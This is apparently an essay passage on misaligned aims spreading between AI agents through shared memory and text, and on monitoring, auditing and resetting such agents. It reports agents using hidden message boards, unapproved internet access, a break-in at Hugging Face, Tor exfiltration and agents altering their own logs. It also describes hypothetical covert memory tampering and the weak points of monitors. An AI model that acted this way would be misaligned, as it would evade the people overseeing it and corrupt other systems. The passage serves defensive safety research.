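Mallen then argues that ambitious long-term aims tend to spread. Unlike an agent that only wants to finish its current task, an agent with such an aim has a reason to pass it on, because more agents would then work toward it. Long-term aims could therefore become common even if they start out rare.

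Agents can also pass on aims through shared codebases and internet posts. Later agents may copy a tendency they see in this text even if nobody intended it. A more capable agent might start a rogue internal deployment, in which copies of the model run inside the company but outside the company's control. It could then secretly edit other agents' memory files or system prompts. Mallen also mentions tampering with the servers that run the model, but this isn't in-context learning because it would change the model's computation directly.

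The last part of the argument is a comparison with deceptive alignment, in which a model has a harmful aim by the end of training and must hide it through nearly all of its developer's tests. A model that picks up its aim after release has nothing to hide during those tests, so it could become dangerous with less skill at deception.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an earlier version of the argument, describes a hypothetical AI system that dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally leaves a note about it in a memory that people can't read. Later copies read these notes and care more about the issue, until they try to take power over the company, for example by secretly corrupting the training data of future models. Auditors would struggle to reproduce this in advance, because it depends on which notes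 survive over a long deployment. According to the essay, there were no clear examples of such spread at the time.

Mallen's main real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a while often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The episode shows that an odd trait can spread during deployment. But Grok did this in public and had no apparent long-term plan, so this is weak evidence about the ambitious aims that worry Mallen most.

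Whether an aim spreads depends on how many agents encounter it and how many of them pass it on. Suppose each affected agent leaves text that n others read, and each reader takes up the aim and passes it on with probability p. Each affected agent produces n × p new ones on average, so the aim spreads if n × p is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If p were 7%, the rate at which Mythos Preview continued sabotage, each affected agent's text would need at least 15 readers for the aim to spread. With 10 readers, 100 affected agents would lead to 70 new ones, then 49. With 20, the number of new ones would grow by 40% each round.

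The 7% is only an illustration, because an agent that continues a task hasn't necessarily adopted its aim or passed it on. But the calculation shows why shared text matters. A private memory file might have only one reader, while hundreds of agents read OpenAI's accidental message board in July 2026. The calculation also shows why Mallen focuses on long-term aims, because an agent with such an aim would try to raise both n and p.

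### Anthropic's assessment and the objections

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on this danger, and an earlier Anthropic risk report had a section with the same heading. Mallen found no similar discussion in reports on recent models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI or Meta.

Anthropic imagines an agent that comes across text that triggers a harmful aim, then tries to pass the aim on to other sessions. It could do so by editing code, sending internal messages or asking employees to post things online, but automated monitors or employees may read the text it uses. If such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, Anthropic expects somebody would probably notice it. A first attempt might also fail to spread the aim and still be detected. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from the model was "very low,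 but higher than for previous models".

This argument works best for harm that takes days or that people can undo. It also depends on agents being unable to hide their messages. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview didn't seem to use coded reasoning during training and that recent models struggled to write complex ciphers. The company accepted that agents might find unmonitored channels, including on the open internet, but thought the model usually lacked the care and strategic skill to plan around Anthropic's security.

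Mallen largely agreed with this assessment of Mythos Preview, but he objected that the report's overall conclusions didn't account for the danger and relied on the assumption that a model's aims at the start of a deployment would be representative of its aims later on. He also expected models to overcome their weakness at planning fairly soon, which would remove one of Anthropic's main reasons for confidence.

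The incidents of July 2026 suggest that he was right to worry about this. OpenAI's agents communicated through text, but OpenAI didn't stop them before some broke into Hugging Face. That happened in OpenAI's tests, so it doesn't directly refute what Anthropic wrote about its own safeguards, but it shows that visible text can spread widely before anyone stops it. The agents mostly spread methods for passing a test, and Anthropic described its own models' behaviour in other incidents as reckless pursuit of a task. Neither case is a clear example of a new long-term aim spreading.

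A developer might also argue that earlier models never spread harmful aims, so a slightly better one probably won't either. Mallen finds this somewhat persuasive if the new deployment closely resembles the old ones. But better planning and stealth would make it possible for such aims to spread, so a clean record from weaker models is little evidence about stronger ones. He also doubts that early failed attempts would provide enough warning. An agent with a long-term aim might wait for a good opportunity, so most attempts would happen when they could succeed.

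Another objection is that a persona copied from context may be too shallow to spread. The models Berczi and colleagues tested were mostly playing a role, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly stopped giving misaligned answers when told to prioritise safety. A few true examples also greatly weakened the effect of false ones. Real deployments are full of ordinary work, which might keep pulling an agent back to its normal behaviour. Mallen himself expects any tendencies that current models pass on unintentionally to be either fairly trivial or easy to notice.

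Shallow role-play can still do damage, because a command that deletes a database has the same effect whether or not the agent is playing a role. The shallowness is a better reason to doubt that an aim will spread than to doubt that it will cause harm. To spread, an aim has to last from one task to the next, and the agent has to write it down again for others to read.

Researchers could test this directly by letting an agent take up a persona in one session, then giving it an unrelated task in a new session with only its notes carried over. If the agent still pursued the persona's aim and wrote new notes to promote it, the role-play objection would be much weaker. The tests by Rodríguez Salgado and UK AISI measure only whether a model carries on with its current task.

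## Monitoring agents that keep memory

Safety tests before release usually start with an empty memory, but a deployed agent may have accumulated a lot of it. In Kwon and colleagues' notation, the tests measure π(a | q, C₀; θ), where C₀ holds little besides the test's own instructions. Months later, the agent follows π(a | q, Cₜ; θ), where Cₜ includes the memory it has built up. The weights θ haven't changed, so the test results are still informative, but they don't cover a context that didn't exist during testing. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, became much less likely to refuse malicious requests once it had its own notes to read.

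Agents that run the same model also become less alike over time. If a thousand customers each use their own agent for months, the agents will have a thousand different memories, and an audit of one is only weak evidence about the other 999.

### What a monitor has to cover

When an agent's weights are fixed, a lasting change in its behaviour must come from something else, usually text that it reads. A reviewer therefore needs to know who wrote each note in the agent's memory, how the software later shortened or merged it, which notes the agent loaded for a particular task, and what the agent did next.

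Memory here includes anything that one agent can write and another can later read, even if it was built for another purpose. OpenAI reports that its agents wrote messages into folder names in a software repository. A monitor that read only the official memory files would have missed these messages.

Checking that the agent completed its task isn't enough either. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes an agent that reads an imported note telling it to use a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a default rule, and the original note later disappears. In a new session, a user asks for a routine summary that should name Northstar Travel as the recipient. The agent completes the summary but names Harbor Clearing. A reviewer who saw only one of these sessions could easily have approved it, because the agent was just saving or following a preference.

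### Evidence that builds up over many sessions

Reviewing sessions one by one works for a blatant act, such as deleting a database. It works badly for slow change, because each session may look only slightly odd. A monitor that links an agent's sessions can add up the evidence using Bayes' rule:

odds after n sessions = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is a likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the monitor's observations in that session if the agent is misbehaving with their probability if it is behaving normally.

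Suppose the prior odds that an agent is misbehaving are 1 to 1,000, and the behavior seen in each session is 1.3 times as likely if the agent is misbehaving as if it isn't. After one session the odds are 1.3 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.13%, which is too low for a reviewer to act on. If the monitor links 20 sessions from the same agent, and each is independent evidence, the combined ratio is 1.3²⁰, or about 190. That raises the odds to 190 to 1,000, a probability of about 16%. A monitor that assesses each session separately stays at about 0.13%, however many sessions it reviews.

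At a 16% probability of misbehaviour, about five in six agents with such a record would not be misbehaving. That justifies a closer look but probably not a shutdown. It would take 27 such sessions for misbehaviour to become more likely than not.

The example makes detection look easier than it may be, because every session supports the same conclusion. Suppose instead that a normal agent edits a log file in 10% of its sessions and a misbehaving one does so in 13%. A session with an edit has a ratio of 1.3, but a session without one has a ratio of 0.87/0.90, or about 0.97, which counts slightly in the agent's favour. Evidence against a misbehaving agent would then build up slowly, taking about 1,500 sessions on average to reach even odds.

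Real sessions aren't independent, either, so someone who multiplied all 20 ratios would accuse many innocent agents. If one odd note leads the agent to edit the log every time, the 20 edits count as a single piece of evidence, and the probability is still about 0.13%. If the 20 sessions fall into four groups, each with its own cause, the ratio is 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, and the probability is about 0.3%. Sessions can also share a user, a codebase or a monitor that keeps making the same mistake.

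Links between sessions can also make the evidence stronger than the formula implies. Copying a password in one session might be routine, and so might logging in to an unfamiliar server a week later. But the two together are alarming if the password was for that server.

*NEXUS* (2026) measured how much this kind of history helps, though only for turns within one session. The researchers wrote 120 sessions, 95 of which contained an unsafe sequence of steps, such as gathering data in one turn and sending it out in another. When their safety program checked each turn separately, it caught none of the 95. When it also kept a record of the data the agent had seen, the permissions it had collected, its repeated unsafe attempts and its costs, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on the other 25.

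Real sessions would probably be messier than the ones the researchers wrote. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the true false alarm rate could also be as high as 14%, which at a large company would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had several warnings that it didn't connect. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't allowed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the repository at administrator level. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand what the communication meant, and testing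 resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Recording and reviewing memories

The simplest defence is to record where each memory came from. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a store that labels every entry with its source type, the agent that wrote it, the time, and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text). The store is append-only, so agents can add entries but can't erase old ones. Software checks each new entry for anomalies, such as a changed version of something already stored.

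SafeHarness has a language model check every later action if anomalies and other violations make up more than 30% of a recent window of activity. Because the window covers only recent activity, a long clean history can't hide a sudden burst of violations. But this rule is poorly suited to slow change, because an agent that picks up one bad lesson a week may never come near 30%.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps a history of every change to a memory, so an investigator can isolate everything a particular agent wrote. It also gives each agent a trust score. In one test, an agent wrote normally for a while and then began adding entries that contradicted earlier ones, and its score fell by 72%. The test didn't measure how much damage the bad entries could do before the score fell.

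Such records would help with the expense summaries by showing that the rule about Harbor Clearing came from an imported note, not from the user. They would help less when an agent draws a bad lesson from ordinary work. For example, Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent came to associate refunds with high ratings. A record of that lesson could correctly list the agent, the date and a real conversation even though the lesson was bad.

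Someone therefore has to check the content of the memory, but comparing it with its listed sources can lead to rejecting valid memories or accepting unsupported ones. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that an agent may list only some of the evidence behind a valid memory, so a strict checker would discard a useful memory. A memory can also combine true facts into a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. For example, a customer may have received a refund and then left a high rating, but that doesn't show that refunds lead to high ratings.

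A reviewer can check a memory once, when the agent writes it, or each time the agent loads it for a task. Checking at loading takes more work, but the reviewer can see what the agent is about to do with the memory. That context matters because a note such as "Coffee helped my headache" is harmless in a diary but a poor basis for medical advice. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) proposes monitoring for risk when the agent loads a memory.

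Xie and colleagues tested whether agents could review their own memories. In one condition, they only told the agents to evaluate memories critically and reject unsafe advice. In another, they also gave the agents a tool for correcting a misleading entry before answering. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without biased feedback from users:

| | Advice, round 1 | Advice, round 3 | Tool tasks, round 1 | Tool tasks, round 3 |
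|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 67 | 55 | 75 | 84 |
| With safety instruction | 46 | 32 | 68 | 80 |
| With correction tool | 19 | 14 | 54 | 63 |

The correction tool helped more than the instruction, although some of its advantage on the advice questions probably came from web search, which the agents received with it. When simulated users praised risky answers, Gemini's rate with the tool rose from 19% to 30% over the three rounds. Most models also got worse at identifying misleading memories over the rounds, which is a bad sign for agents that have to review months of notes.

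The correction tool didn't always help. Xie and colleagues also tested it with A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system that organises and links the notes. On tool tasks with A-MEM, the correction tool raised Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses from 60% to 74% in the first round and from 72% to 84% in the third. Operators should therefore test a defence with the memory system they use.

### Comparing an agent with and without its memory

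Fixed weights help defenders because whatever an agent has learned since its release is text, which people can read, compare with an earlier copy and delete. This is harder to do with behavior encoded across billions of weights.

A tester can also run the same task with and without the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests keeping the history and the task the same, changing one thing, and tracing the effect on what the agent loads and does. If the bad behaviour disappears when the tester removes a note, the note probably helped cause it.

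Suppose one of an agent's 512 notes causes the behaviour. The tester can find it in nine rounds by removing half the notes, checking whether the behaviour stops, and repeating the process on whichever half contains the note. Each round may take a thousand or more runs, though, because a model's output varies and small changes in the rate of a rare behaviour are hard to detect.

This search can fail if the behaviour depends on two notes together, such as one with the location of a password and another with permission to use it. Ordinary notes can also matter. The survey cites the MemoryDojo benchmark, in which adding harmless interactions changed how often a poisoned memory affected later tasks. A tester who removes the ordinary notes might therefore see different behaviour than would occur in real use.

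The comparison can also show that memory isn't causing the unsafe behavior. On Xie and colleagues' tool tasks, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses in the first round 60% of the time with A-MEM and 78% of the time with no memory. An operator who wiped that agent's memory as a precaution would have made it less safe.

### Separating agents and resetting them

Redwood Research suggests giving agents several independent memory banks, running some agents without any memory, and periodically deleting what the others have stored.

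Separate memory banks limit how many agents can read a bad note. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 7% chance of taking up a harmful aim and passing it on. If 100 agents share one bank, each affected agent has 99 possible readers and produces about seven new cases. If the agents are split into ten groups of ten, each with its own bank, an affected agent has nine possible readers and produces about 0.6 new cases, so the aim tends to die out. Separate banks also let the operator compare groups and notice when one starts to behave differently. But useful discoveries don't spread between groups either, so each group may have to solve a problem that an agent in another group has already solved.

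A reset returns the agent to the state that testers examined. The operator should keep the monitor's records when resetting the agent, because otherwise the count of suspicious sessions also goes back to zero.

A reset is complete only if it finds everything the agent wrote. A summary can preserve a bad lesson after someone deletes the original note, and other agents may have copied it into their own files. The survey on memory security lists checking that deletion worked as one of the main gaps in current defences. OpenAI says that after agents reused keys left behind by earlier ones, its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Deleting text also doesn't undo harm the agent has already done, or habits a model picked up in training while the text was there.

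Resetting an agent also erases useful memory. A complete wipe would have lowered the success rate of Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent by about 20 percentage points until it learned again. But in one of their environments, a handful of early records provided most of the gain, so a company might be able to reset its agents often without losing much performance if it restarts them with a few notes that people have checked.

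### Repeating safety tests with real memories

A developer can load a copy of a working agent's memory into a separate instance of the model and rerun the original safety tests. *Remembering More, Risking More* uses a similar method with artificial histories. For one group of agents, it compared an empty memory with memories built from 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated work for software developers. It also tested eight memory designs on simulated office assistants, including one at a medical practice with about 4,000 interactions.

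Testing with harmless histories can reveal whether memory weakens a model's caution even when there is no attacker. But a 20,000-token history fills only 2% of a million-token context window, and a busy agent could produce that much text in a few minutes.

Longer artificial histories wouldn't completely solve the problem, because they can't reproduce the many rounds in which real agents kept some notes and dropped others. This is a strong reason to repeat audits during deployment, using the memories agents have accumulated. Redwood Research warns that repeated audits take substantial resources, and that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model.

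Testing a random sample could easily miss a rare problem. If one agent in 1,000 has a memory that makes it dangerous, even a test that always detects the problem has only a 26% chance of finding a case among 300 agents. A 95% chance requires testing about 3,000. It would probably be better to start with notes that many agents read, or that agents have suddenly begun to refer to more often, which Redwood Research suggests tracking.

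Real memories also contain personal information. An assistant at a medical practice might store notes on patients' illnesses, which its developer can't simply hand to an auditing team. SuperLocalMemory keeps all its data on the user's machine and supports the right to erasure under European data protection law. Local storage protects privacy, but it also prevents the developer from watching for changes across many users.

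An append-only store preserves memories that a person may ask a company to delete. The company could erase a memory's text and keep only its hash, the time it was written and the name of the agent that wrote it. Investigators could then tell that the memory had existed and match it to any surviving copy, but without a copy they couldn't read it.

### The work of investigating

A developer can store every session without understanding what happened in them. Wijk and colleagues received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board at OpenAI. Most were encoded pieces of files, and the investigators' software sorted the rest into about 63,000 messages. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need about 50 working years to read them all at 100,000 tokens a day, Epoch AI's rough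 estimate for human reading and thinking.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of the reading used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to trust the agents for much of the rest.

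Choosing which transcripts to read was also difficult. The original plan was to spend two days on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and they substantially expanded and revised their report. A search for signs of the final attack will tend to miss agents that contributed earlier, for example by working out a method that others used.

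The transcripts didn't give the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had altered parts of their own records.

The analysis agents were also reading the same kind of text that had drawn other agents into the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worried that transcripts full of collusion might also bring collusion to mind for the analysis agents, and that these agents might then mislead the people they were working for. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it if it had lied.

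Any language-model monitor has this weakness, because what it reads can change its behavior. Redwood Research suggests using a copy of the model as the monitor but withholding the agent's long-term memories from it. This monitor is less likely to pick up a bad aim from those memories. But it may miss a harmful action that can be understood only with them, and it costs more to run because it can't reuse the agent's computation.

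A monitor without any history also couldn't connect one session with the next. One compromise is to have a fresh monitor read each session and report only a few scores or facts, which ordinary software then combines. NEXUS already carries lists and counters from turn to turn, with no extra model to interpret them. The compromise should make it harder for one persuasive transcript to influence how the monitor judges the next, though nobody seems to have tested it over months of real sessions.

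### What developers say they monitor

In March, OpenAI used a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents after their sessions ended and send suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding work and paid less attention to research workloads, such as the hacking tests behind the July incident.

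OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning, actions and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

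OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That's plausible, because the agents often wrote very openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI judged the system on an incident it had already studied closely, so this is weak evidence of how well the system would recognise an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The layers above it are, in order, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

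In addition to monitoring, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes for models under research and safeguards that block dangerous use by customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains the limits of the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers search for bad behaviour.

OpenAI is developing triggers for escalating an alert that include unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. This may be the most relevant change for agents with memory, because a message left for a later agent could then be grounds for escalation even if neither agent had yet done anything harmful.

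The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident through general security monitoring. On 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now introducing monitoring that can do this during an evaluation, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

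In its April risk report, Anthropic relied partly on automated monitors and employees to notice harmful text spreading between agents. Mallen found no discussion of this danger in Google DeepMind's recent reports.
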